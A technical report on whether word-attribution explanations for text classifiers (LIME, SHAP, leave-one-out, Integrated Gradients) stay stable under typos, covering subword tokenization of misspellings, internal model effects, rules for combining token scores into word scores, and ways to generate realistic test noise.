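# Stability of Word-Attribution Explanations for Text Classifiers under Typos and Everyday User Noise

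## Word attributions and what it means for them to be stable

Word attribution explains the decisions of a text classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "urgent" or "spam" to a piece of text. Each word receives a score for how much it pushed the classifier towards its label, and the interface usually highlights the few words with the highest scores. Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method, the explainer, computes them after the decision without changing the classifier. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) identifies LIME and SHAP as the two most widely adopted explainers.

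Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag incoming messages that need human review. A customer writes, "I never recieved the refund and your agent threatened to close my account today." The classifier flags the message, and the reviewer's screen highlights "threatened" as the main reason. If someone corrects "recieved" to "received" and runs the message again, the classifier still flags it with almost the same probability, but the screen now highlights "refund" instead. A reviewer who relies on the highlight would send the first version to the staff conduct team and the second to the payments desk.

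Something close to this has happened in practice. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers used for HR triage and financial compliance screening at the software company Workday. Auditors there objected to the explanations because correcting a typo significantly altered the "reason" for a risk flag. The paper mentions this in one sentence and doesn't say how many times it happened, so it is evidence that the problem occurs but not of how often.

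### Where the probabilities come from

A classifier with K labels returns K probabilities that add up to 1 and assigns the label with the highest probability. Explainers work on the probability because changes to the text shift it by small amounts but usually leave the label the same. The two main kinds of classifier compute these probabilities differently.

An encoder classifier is a model such as BERT or RoBERTa with a classification layer on top. BERT splits the text into subword tokens (words or pieces of words) and places a special marker in front of them. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base version, and in each layer the vector for every token takes in information from all the others. The final vector of the marker, *h*, holds 768 numbers and stands for the whole text. The classification layer turns it into one raw score *z* per label, and the softmax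 function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y_k \mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z = Wh + b$$

Developers usually train the weights *W* and all of BERT's parameters together on labelled examples, as *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that attention runs in both directions, so *h* carries context from the entire text. Changing one word can therefore alter what every other word contributes.

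An LLM classifier is a large generative model, such as Llama or Qwen, that receives a prompt asking it to name a label. Its ordinary output is text. Searching the reply for a label's name is enough to classify, but *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that this yields no probabilities. One way round is to ask the model to write a number. Another is to stop where the answer begins and read the probabilities of the possible next tokens. In *System1-Arena* (2026), for example, the prompt tells the model to reply with the label only and lists the options as A to D, and the researchers read off the log-probabilities of those four letters. If *q* is the model's next-token probability and *t<sub>k</sub>* the token for label *k*, then

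$$P(y_k \mid x)=\frac{q(t_k \mid \text{prompt with } x)}{\sum_j q(t_j \mid \text{prompt with } x)}$$

When a label has several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes", its probability is the sum of theirs. Longer labels can share a beginning, as a bank's "card_arrived" and "card_declined" do, so the first token may not separate them. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) arranges the labels in a tree of tokens and runs the model several times to follow the branches.

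Many LLM services do not expose these numbers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log-probabilities on request. With the rest, deleting a word shows only whether the label changed. If the bank's flag remains when either "threatened" or "refund" is deleted on its own, both words score zero and the explanation does not show how much either one mattered.

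### Four ways to score a word

Leave-one-out is the simplest explainer. It queries the classifier once on the full text *x* and once more for each word *w<sub>i</sub>* with that word missing, which makes *n* + 1 queries for *n* words. The score is the fall in the probability of the label originally predicted, ŷ:

$$\text{Imp}(w_i)=P(\hat{y}\mid x)-P(\hat{y}\mid x \text{ without } w_i)$$

Some invented numbers show how the bank's highlight could move. With the typo, the flag has a probability of 0.91, which falls to 0.62 without "threatened" and to 0.66 without "refund", so the two words score 0.29 and 0.25. With the typo corrected, the probability is 0.93, and the same deletions lower it to 0.70 and 0.65, so the scores are 0.23 and 0.28. The top word changes from "threatened" to "refund", even though none of the three probabilities moves by more than 0.08.

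Scores can also be negative. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used an early form of the method, based on the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In a negative film review that praised one "revelatory performance", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90, meaning the classifier did better without it.

Deleting one word at a time understates the importance of redundant words. For example, a classifier might give a two-word text a 0.92 probability of being flagged, compared with 0.90 if either word is deleted and 0.10 if both are. Leave-one-out then scores each word at only 0.02, even though either word alone raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.90. LIME and SHAP can account for this overlap because they delete several words at once.

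LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, who proposed approximating any classifier, in the neighbourhood of one input, by a model simple enough to read. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, spell out what the default software does with a text of *d* distinct words:

1. Draw a number *s* between 1 and *d* at random, pick *s* of the words at random, and delete every occurrence of them.
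2. Query the classifier on what remains and record the probability *y<sub>i</sub>* of the label.
3. Repeat this *n* times (5,000 by default), noting for each shortened text which words are present (*z<sub>ij</sub>* = 1) and which are missing (*z<sub>ij</sub>* = 0).
4. Give each shortened text a weight π<sub>i</sub> that shrinks as more words go missing.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the word scores.

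The fit minimises a weighted squared error plus a small penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat{\beta}=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

$$\pi_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

At the default width ν = 0.25, a text missing a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has 0.02. Since *s* is equally likely to take any value, the average sample is missing about half its words. LIME's scores therefore depend heavily on the classifier's output for fragments that few customers would send.

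What counts as "deleting" a word is a convention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a version that replaces the word with a placeholder for an unknown word. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME gives large coefficients to the decisive words when the classifier is a simple decision tree or a linear model over word frequencies, though these classifiers are far simpler than BERT.

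SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff. Write *N* for the set of all *n* words and *f*(*S*) for the output when only the words in *S* are present. The score of word *i* is

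$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference the word makes when it joins a given group of other words. The fraction weights the groups so that the sum equals the word's average contribution over every order in which the words could be added. In the two-word text above, each word adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so each scores 0.41. The two scores add up to 0.82, the difference between the empty text (0.10) and the full one (0.92). Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

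The trouble is the number of groups, which doubles with every extra word and passes a million at twenty. In practice people estimate the values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does it with a weighted linear fit like LIME's, but with weights that recover the Shapley values when the fit covers every group:

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For a ten-word text, a group of one or nine words counts seventy times as much as a group of five. LIME would give the one-word group almost no weight. SHAP has other variants, and *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses one of them, Partition SHAP, in its toolkit for comparing explainers on text. Tools also differ in what they put in place of an absent word, so two SHAP results for the same text may differ.

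Integrated Gradients works from inside the model. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes, and reading it at the actual input can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the climb. Their remedy is to add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x′* to the real input *x*:

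$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the input numbers are the entries of each token's embedding, the vector that represents it, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. A word's score is the sum of the attributions for its entries. The word scores should add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. If the sum is off, users should take smaller steps along the line.

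Explainers can give different attributions even without sampling error. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

For the bank's 14-word message, the costs compare as follows.

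| Explainer | Access it needs | Work for 14 words | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Label probabilities | 15 queries | No |
| LIME | Label probabilities | 5,000 queries by default | Yes |
| SHAP | Label probabilities | 16,384 word groups for exact values, fewer for estimates | Usually |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients, so the model itself | 20 to 300 gradient computations | No |

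### Stability and its neighbours

Worry about unstable explanations took shape in work on tables and images. In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations" and proposed a way to measure failures. Around an input *x*, look for the nearby input *x′* that maximises

$$\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

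where *e* is the list of scores. A large value means that a small step in the input produced a big jump in the explanation. LIME and SHAP held steady on a linear classifier and varied considerably between neighbouring points on a small neural network. In one photograph of a dog, a change nearly invisible to the eye moved the predicted class from 0.7308 to 0.7307 and gave a remarkably different gradient-based explanation. The search picks the worst case on purpose, so its results are no estimate of what ordinary noise does.

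The formula is hard to apply to text, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) noted in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, because there is nothing halfway between "recieved" and "received" and no obvious distance between two sentences. A working definition for text has to refer to meaning, so stability here is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. In a medical example from Burger, Chen and Le (2023), *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, a patient's description mentions a rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicts peptic ulcers. Replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" does not change the prediction, but it moves "joint" from third to eleventh in LIME's list. Their algorithm searched for replacements that would disturb the list, so this edit, too, was deliberately chosen.

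Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated explanations of the same text. Random sampling in the explainer causes it. Leave-one-out has no such variation when the classifier is deterministic, but a typo can still change its top word, as in the bank's message.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with the words people would pick. The two can differ widely, as Ribeiro and colleagues show with a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words it relied on included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An explanation that lists these words is implausible but probably faithful, and it was useful because it exposed a bad dataset. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more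 about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. A judge who sees one for a reoffending prediction may take it for the model's actual reasoning.

A stable explanation is not necessarily plausible or faithful. An explainer that always highlighted the angriest word in a message would be stable under most typos and often plausible, but it would reveal nothing about the classifier. If a typo makes the classifier rely on different words, a faithful explanation has to change. In Dhaini and colleagues' comparison on film reviews, SHAP scored best on plausibility, while DeepLIFT, a gradient-based relative of Integrated Gradients, scored best on faithfulness.

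*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows theoretically that when features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Words constantly overlap in this way, so word attributions may face the same limit. However, the paper's extension to text is preliminary. It relies on attention weights (the model's internal measure of how much one token draws on another), and it measures instability from retraining the model, not from typos.

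Terms vary between papers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, uses "continuity" for what this report calls stability, "consistency" for the absence of run-to-run variation, "correctness" for faithfulness and "coherence" for plausibility. For Lundberg and Lee, "consistency" instead requires that a word's score not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes more.

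### What a stability test has to settle

The noise used to test stability should resemble what users type, and it must not change the meaning of the text. If an edit deletes "never" from the bank's message, the message then means that the customer has received the refund, and an unchanged explanation would be suspicious. The noise should also suit the language, since slips on an English keyboard are a weak guide to errors in Urdu. Zia and Malik observe that research on explanations has dealt overwhelmingly with English and other left-to-right languages.

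The explainer's settings must also be identical for the clean and the noisy text. They include the number of samples, the convention for absent words and, with an LLM classifier, the prompt and the label tokens. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the LIME score of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. If such a setting changed between the two runs, a tester could mistake the result for the effect of a typo. The tester also has to know how much the explainer's scores vary on unchanged text, because only a change beyond that amount can be attributed to the edit.

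Comparing the two explanations then requires deciding whether "recieved" in one list counts as the same word as "received" in the other, and how much of each list to compare. Zhang and colleagues use the flip rate, the share of texts whose top-scored word changes. The bank's message counts as a failure by this measure because its top two words, "threatened" and "refund", swap places. It is still a perfect match by the overlap of the top two words, which ignores their order.

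Whether instability is a flaw in an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests, that a model reaches similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if its explanations differ for near-identical inputs and outputs. The assumption is open to doubt, since a network may reach the same label through different reasoning when a word is misspelled. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish two purposes. A developer debugging the classifier wants to see every influence, including erratic ones. Someone using the classifier to understand the subject matter needs the influences that persist across similar inputs, and for this purpose they suggest that the explanation may need to be more stable than the model itself.

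## What a misspelling changes in the model and in the explanation

A typo can change a word attribution even when it doesn't change the predicted label. The tokenizer splits the misspelt word into different pieces, and the model computes different internal vectors from them. The explainer then runs the model on shortened versions of the text, many of which still contain the typo.

### From one token to several

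BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, has a fixed vocabulary. When a word is missing from it, the tokenizer takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this with the rest. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show this with a film review. "Nature" is a single token, but the mistyped "natuee" becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e", where ## marks the continuation of a word. "Rathee", for "rather", becomes "rat" and "##hee", and "rat" is a word unrelated to the review.

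Tokenizers differ in where they cut. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, list what several of them do with "doctor" and the typo "doctro":

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| ByT5 (reads single bytes) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

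Some typos leave a word as a single token. A tokenizer trained on web text may have a token for a common misspelling such as "teh", and other typos produce a different real word. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models in TokSuite answer wrongly, although both words are single tokens.

Those 14 models have about a billion parameters each, share their architecture, starting weights and training-token budget, and differ only in the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues gave them multiple-choice completions such as "The capital of France is", both clean and altered by native speakers, and measured what share of their clean accuracy the models lost on the altered versions. With noise such as typos, scanning errors and missing spaces, the models lost 15% on average in English and 21% in the other languages. The ranking of tokenizers depends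 on the type of noise. On English typos, the model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost 8% and the one with GPT-4o's lost 24%, but on English keyboard slips they lost 22% and 13%. The general-knowledge questions come from a base set of only 40, so small differences mean little. The models choose an answer by comparing likelihoods, much as an LLM classifier chooses a label, but the questions test factual knowledge, and the researchers computed no explanations.

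### How the model reassembles the word

Language models can often recover a word from its pieces. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer they checked whether the vector at the last piece was closest to the original word's embedding. At the best layer this held for more than 80% of the split words, compared with about 40% of words with a typo. About a third of the misspelt words did not match the original at any layer. The test is strict, since a vector can carry much of a word's meaning without being closest to that word.

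Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the recovery happens by artificially splitting correctly spelt words. In an early layer, attention carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the layer's feed-forward part combines the two. They tested this by swapping signals between words. The model recovers "poor" from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". When they copied the attention output for "poor" into the run for "error", later layers represented "poor".

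Recovery also depends on where the word is split. The model recovers "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" and predicts sensible next words such as "technology". Given "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". When Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the match with the intact word improved smoothly, with no threshold. If typos behave like these splits, a classifier may partly recognise a misspelt word.

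A typo both splits a word and changes its letters. To separate the two effects, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". They compared the typo "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", with the correct word split into "y" and "oung". They then looked for neurons more active on the typo than on either the clean or the split version. Switching off the top 0.5% of these in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on definitions with a typo and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean definitions, so the model also uses these neurons on correctly spelled text.

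Many of the neurons are in the middle layers, where models draw on the wider context. If neighbouring words help the model recognise a misspelt one, deleting a neighbour removes the evidence that neighbour provides and also makes the misspelt word harder to recognise. The neighbour's score would then rise for a reason absent from the clean text. Tsuji and colleagues did not compute word attributions, so this is a prediction. All three studies also used generative models, and BERT may reassemble words differently because its attention runs in both directions.

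### Attention and internal vectors

Misspelt words also draw attention away from the rest of the text. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on question answering, commonsense and mathematics, and measured the share of attention that went to the pieces of corrupted words. When 30% of the words had swapped letters, this share was 53% in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. With fillers such as "um", the share stayed below 2.5% and accuracy hardly changed.

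Their evidence that broken-up words, and not just longer prompts, cause the errors is mixed. On 500 mathematics problems, Llama scored 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with neutral padding and 64.2% with keyboard slips that added as many tokens as the padding. With swapped letters, which broke up words just as much as the keyboard slips, it scored 68.2%, better than with padding. A regression over 4,160 examples gives firmer support, since answers were more likely to change from right to wrong when typos fragmented the text more. The kind of fragment also matters, since imitated scanning errors broke up more words than typos did in a 70-billion-parameter Llama but barely affected its accuracy.

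Zhu and colleagues then tried to undo the damage by giving the model the attention pattern from the clean text, the token embeddings from the clean text, or both, on 100 mathematics problems per condition. In Llama, where typos had reduced accuracy by 34 points, clean embeddings recovered 56% of the loss and the two together recovered 71%. Clean attention alone, which directs the model to the right tokens but leaves their embeddings corrupted, increased the loss by 41%. The samples are small and the intervals wide, but clean attention alone also did significant harm in two of the other three models.

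Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared six kinds of noise in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, using 300 passages of Wikipedia text. They measured how well the models predicted the next token, how far their generated text diverged, and how similar their internal vectors stayed. These measures can disagree. When random character changes rose from 30% to 50%, GPT-2's average prediction loss improved, falling from 7.21 to 6.73, but its generated text moved further from the clean version. Keyboard typos and random character changes disturbed the internal vectors most. However, when a typo splits a one-token word into three tokens, every later token shifts two places, so the comparison partly matches vectors for different words. The results are a reason not to assume that a model's internals are unchanged when its output is steady, but the study covers only language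 modelling and does not measure how much a classifier's explanation would change.

### Why the label often survives

Kumar and colleagues tested how typos affect BERT's text classification by replacing random characters with neighbouring keys in both the training and the test data. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with 5% of characters changed, and to 0.62 with 10%. Even the 5% rate is heavy noise, since it damages about 23% of five-letter words.

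Which word contains the typo matters as much as how many typos there are. *Adv-BERT* (2020) reports that a single typo in each film-review sentence lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1% when the word was chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the largest gradient, but only to 91.7% when it was in the word with the smallest. A typo in an unimportant word therefore rarely changes the predicted label.

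The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a 33% accuracy loss for RoBERTa in text classification under synthetic misspellings. It also describes a 2007 experiment in which older classifiers based on word counts coped better than expected with errors in up to 40% of the words.

Typos seem to change the labels of larger generative models less, although the effect varies by task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 of these models with typos modelled on real keyboards. With typos in 10% of the words, the Qwen models' average score hardly changed on XNLI, where the model labels the relation between two sentences, but fell from over 50 to about 45 on reading comprehension. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between tasks. With letters swapped in 10% of the words,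 Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 87.8% to 81.2% on yes/no questions about a passage and from 84.5% to 56.9% on mathematics problems.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the rest of the text can supply the information that the typo damaged. A number in a mathematics problem often appears only once and cannot be guessed. When a swap affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. A complaint often contains several words that point to the same label, so the classifier can lose one and still give the same answer, though the explanation may still change.

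### A different function to explain

LIME, SHAP and leave-one-out all explain a function that takes a pattern of present and missing words and returns a probability. A typo in one word can change that function only on patterns that include the word, which are half of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns for a text of *n* words. The other half leave the word out, so the clean and noisy versions give identical texts and identical probabilities.

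For leave-one-out this has a simple consequence. Let *x* be the clean text, *x′* the same text with a typo in word *t*, and ŷ the label of both. Deleting *t* gives the same text either way, so

$$\text{Imp}'(w_t)-\text{Imp}(w_t)=P(\hat{y}\mid x')-P(\hat{y}\mid x)$$

If the typo barely changes the probability, it barely changes the misspelt word's own score. Any other word *j* can move further, because the typo is still there when *j* is deleted:

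$$\text{Imp}'(w_j)-\text{Imp}(w_j)=\big[P(\hat{y}\mid x')-P(\hat{y}\mid x)\big]-\big[P(\hat{y}\mid x'_{-j})-P(\hat{y}\mid x_{-j})\big]$$

In the bank's message, misspelling "received" as "recieved" lowers the probability of a flag by 0.02 when the text is complete, but by 0.08 when "threatened" is missing. The score of "threatened" is therefore 0.06 higher in the misspelt message, while the score of the misspelt word differs by only 0.02.

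A smaller example shows that such a change can be correct. Suppose a hotel review contains "awful" and "dirty". A model gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.9 if it recognises at least one of these words and 0.1 otherwise. Someone then misspells "awful" so badly that the model no longer recognises it.

| Words present | Clean text | "awful" misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
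| "awful" only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "dirty" only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the clean text the two words are redundant, so leave-one-out gives both 0 and the Shapley value gives each 0.4. After the typo the full text still scores 0.9, so the label and its probability are unchanged. But only "dirty" now supports the label, so it scores 0.8 under both methods and "awful" scores 0. The explanation changed because the model's reliance on the words changed, and an explainer that still gave the two words equal credit would be wrong.

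Partial recognition gives intermediate results. Suppose the misspelt "awful" on its own raises the probability to 0.1 + 0.8*r*, where *r* runs from 0 (unrecognised) to 1 (fully recognised), and the other rows stay the same. The scores are then:

| Method | "awful" | "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.8(1 − *r*) |
| Shapley value | 0.4*r* | 0.8 − 0.4*r* |

At *r* = 0.5, "dirty" scores 0.4 by leave-one-out and 0.6 by the Shapley value. The model's output for the full text is 0.9 at every value of *r*, so the output alone doesn't show how well the model recognized the word.

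Real classifiers often keep the same label while the explanation changes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of BERT, the explanation's top word changed in 47.5% of all cases and in 47.1% of cases where the label stayed the same, so label changes account for very little of the instability. These figures cover deleted and shuffled words as well as typos. They do not measure how many of the changes were justified, which would require separate tests of what the model relied on.

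### From piece scores to word scores

Leave-one-out and LIME usually delete whole words, so they give one score per word. Integrated Gradients, and SHAP when it works on tokens, score each piece of a word separately. Published work combines these scores into a word score in at least three ways. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the SHAP values of a word's pieces, which keeps the total equal to the change in the model's output. *More Than Words* (2021) takes the mean, for instance over the pieces "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" of "ailments". *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum.

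The choice alone can change the ranking. In the invented example below, a typo splits the attribution score for "threatened" across three pieces without changing the total.

| Word | Piece scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "threatened" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "threatned" | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| "refund" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The misspelt word still ranks above "refund" when the scores of its pieces are summed, but it falls below when we take their mean or maximum, even though the model gives the word as much weight as before. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) recommends the mean to make a word's importance independent of how the tokenizer splits it. This works if each piece carries the whole word's score. If the score is divided among the pieces, taking the mean lowers the word's score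 because it was split.

The sum has the opposite weakness, because it can add up errors in the pieces' scores. If a misspelt "account" breaks into four pieces and an inexact estimate gives each a spurious score of 0.08, the sum is 0.32, enough to rank "account" above "threatened", while the mean stays at 0.08. The sum is still easier to defend for stability tests because it preserves the total that Integrated Gradients and SHAP are designed to divide up, but the estimates have to be accurate.

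Gradient-based explainers score every number in a token's embedding, so these scores must first be combined into one score for the token. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways to do this, the mean of the scores and their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the label. For example, scores of 0.3 and −0.3 have a mean of 0 and a norm of 0.42.

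The rule for combining token attributions into a word score matters less on clean English text, where most words are single tokens. In Altıntaş and colleagues' sample, multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits 10% of English words but 52% of Turkish ones. Typos cause more words to be split, so when a stability test compares a clean text with its misspelled version, part of the measured change may come from the combining rule.

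Deleting or masking all the pieces of a word together avoids the problem. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) offers some support for this from speech recordings, where removing whole word segments gave much more consistent scores than scoring small slices and combining them afterwards. Text may behave differently, but this approach is easy to try because it needs only a list of which pieces belong to which word.

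## Making test noise that resembles what users type

A stability test compares the explanations of a clean message and a noisy copy. Testers usually make the copy with a program that adds noise to clean text, because this gives them both versions of every message. If the program's assumptions about how people type are wrong, the test measures stability on messages unlike those users send.

### Kinds of noise

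The examples below alter the bank customer's message, "I never received the refund and your agent threatened to close my account today."

| Noise | Example | Behaviour it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | "refumd" | A finger lands one key off |
| Doubled or extra letter | "closse" | A key registers twice |
| Dropped letter | "thretened" | A key doesn't register |
| Swapped letters | "agnet" | Two fingers strike in the wrong order |
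| Phonetic spelling | "threttened" | The writer spells by sound |
| Spacing error | "myaccount" | The thumb misses the space bar |
| Slang and abbreviation | "ur agent", "2day" | Texting style |
| Character substitution | "thr3at3n3d" | Playful spelling, or dodging a filter |
| Dropped words | "never received refund" | Haste, note-taking |
| Reordered words | "today your agent threatened to close my account" | Writing as one speaks |
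| Paraphrase | "The refund never came, and your agent said he'd shut my account today" | Another customer with the same complaint |

The names of these operations vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues use "swap" to mean exchanging two neighbouring characters. Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, use "charswap" to mean replacing a character with a random one, which is a much less natural error.

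Word deletion and shuffling only loosely imitate what users type. People in a hurry tend to drop small words such as "the", whereas random deletion is just as likely to remove "threatened". Paraphrases usually come from back-translation, in which software translates the text into another language and back. Zhang and colleagues use German. Testers can't control how much back-translation changes the text, and it tends to return tidy standard English, so it imitates rewording better than it imitates careless writing.

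### Generated typos and recorded errors

Better generators model some of the ways people type. MulTypo, which Zhao and colleagues built for 12 languages, picks a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, since long words attract more typos. It is more likely to put the error towards the middle or end of the word. It takes replacement letters from neighbouring keys on that language's keyboard, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. On average, readers judged 10.0 of 15 English sentences with MulTypo errors natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 for a simpler generator that ignored the keyboard. In Arabic the simpler generator scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant.

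The errors that reach a classifier are the ones people failed to notice or didn't bother to fix. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) presents Typoist, a model of phone typing that simulates how people make errors and, unlike most noise generators, how they handle them.

The alternative is to use errors that people really made. The main file in Birkbeck's *Corpora of misspellings for download* has 36,133 misspellings of 6,136 words, mostly from handwritten spelling tests and free writing by schoolchildren, university students and adult literacy students. The Oxford Text Archive, in *corpus containing spelling errors* (2002), attributes most of them to people who were unsure of the spelling, so the collection is a good source of phonetic errors but a poor one for keyboard slips. It also lists each misspelling of a word only once, however common it was, so a program that samples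 evenly from the list will pick "o" for "accordingly" as often as any other misspelling of that word. The smaller Holbrook file on the same page records frequencies.

*GitHub Typo Corpus* (Hagiwara and Mita, 2019) collected 353,055 edits from software projects by searching for changes whose description contained the word "typo". These edits show typed errors in context, such as "trys" for "tries". But 96% of the edits are English, the writers are mostly developers, and the corpus includes only errors that someone later spotted. Social-media normalisation data, such as MultiLexNorm, is closer to how customers write. Annotators pair each unconventional word in a post with its standard form, so testers get both the real noisy text and a clean version.

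Unedited messages show how much a letter-level generator leaves out. The Centre for Research in Applied Linguistics' *Teenage Health Freak Corpus* consists of questions that teenagers typed to an online health adviser. Staff checked 300 messages from 2004 to 2009 by hand and found 466 errors in 6,139 words, or 7.6%. Some words fell into more than one class:

| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
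| Chat style | 125 | "cuz" for "because" |
| Missing apostrophe | 123 | "Im" |
| Phonetic spelling | 83 | "egsisting" for "existing" |
| One letter dropped, swapped, added or replaced by mistyping | 84 | "lieks" for "likes" |
| Misplaced space | 36 | "o fmy" for "of my" |

Simple typing slips, which most stability tests rely on, make up less than a fifth of the errors in this sample. The errors also cluster by writer, since some teenagers avoided chat style entirely and others used it throughout. A generator that adds the same amount of noise to every message does not reproduce this variation between writers. The sample is small and predates most smartphone typing, so the proportions today may be quite different.

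### How many errors people leave in

The largest measurements come from copying tasks. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, had 168,960 volunteers copy 15 English sentences each on a physical keyboard. They measured the uncorrected error rate as the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the typed sentence into the original, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The average rate was 1.17%, and 90% of people stayed below 2.66%. The rate was 1.78% for the slowest tenth of typists and 0.71% for the fastest tenth.

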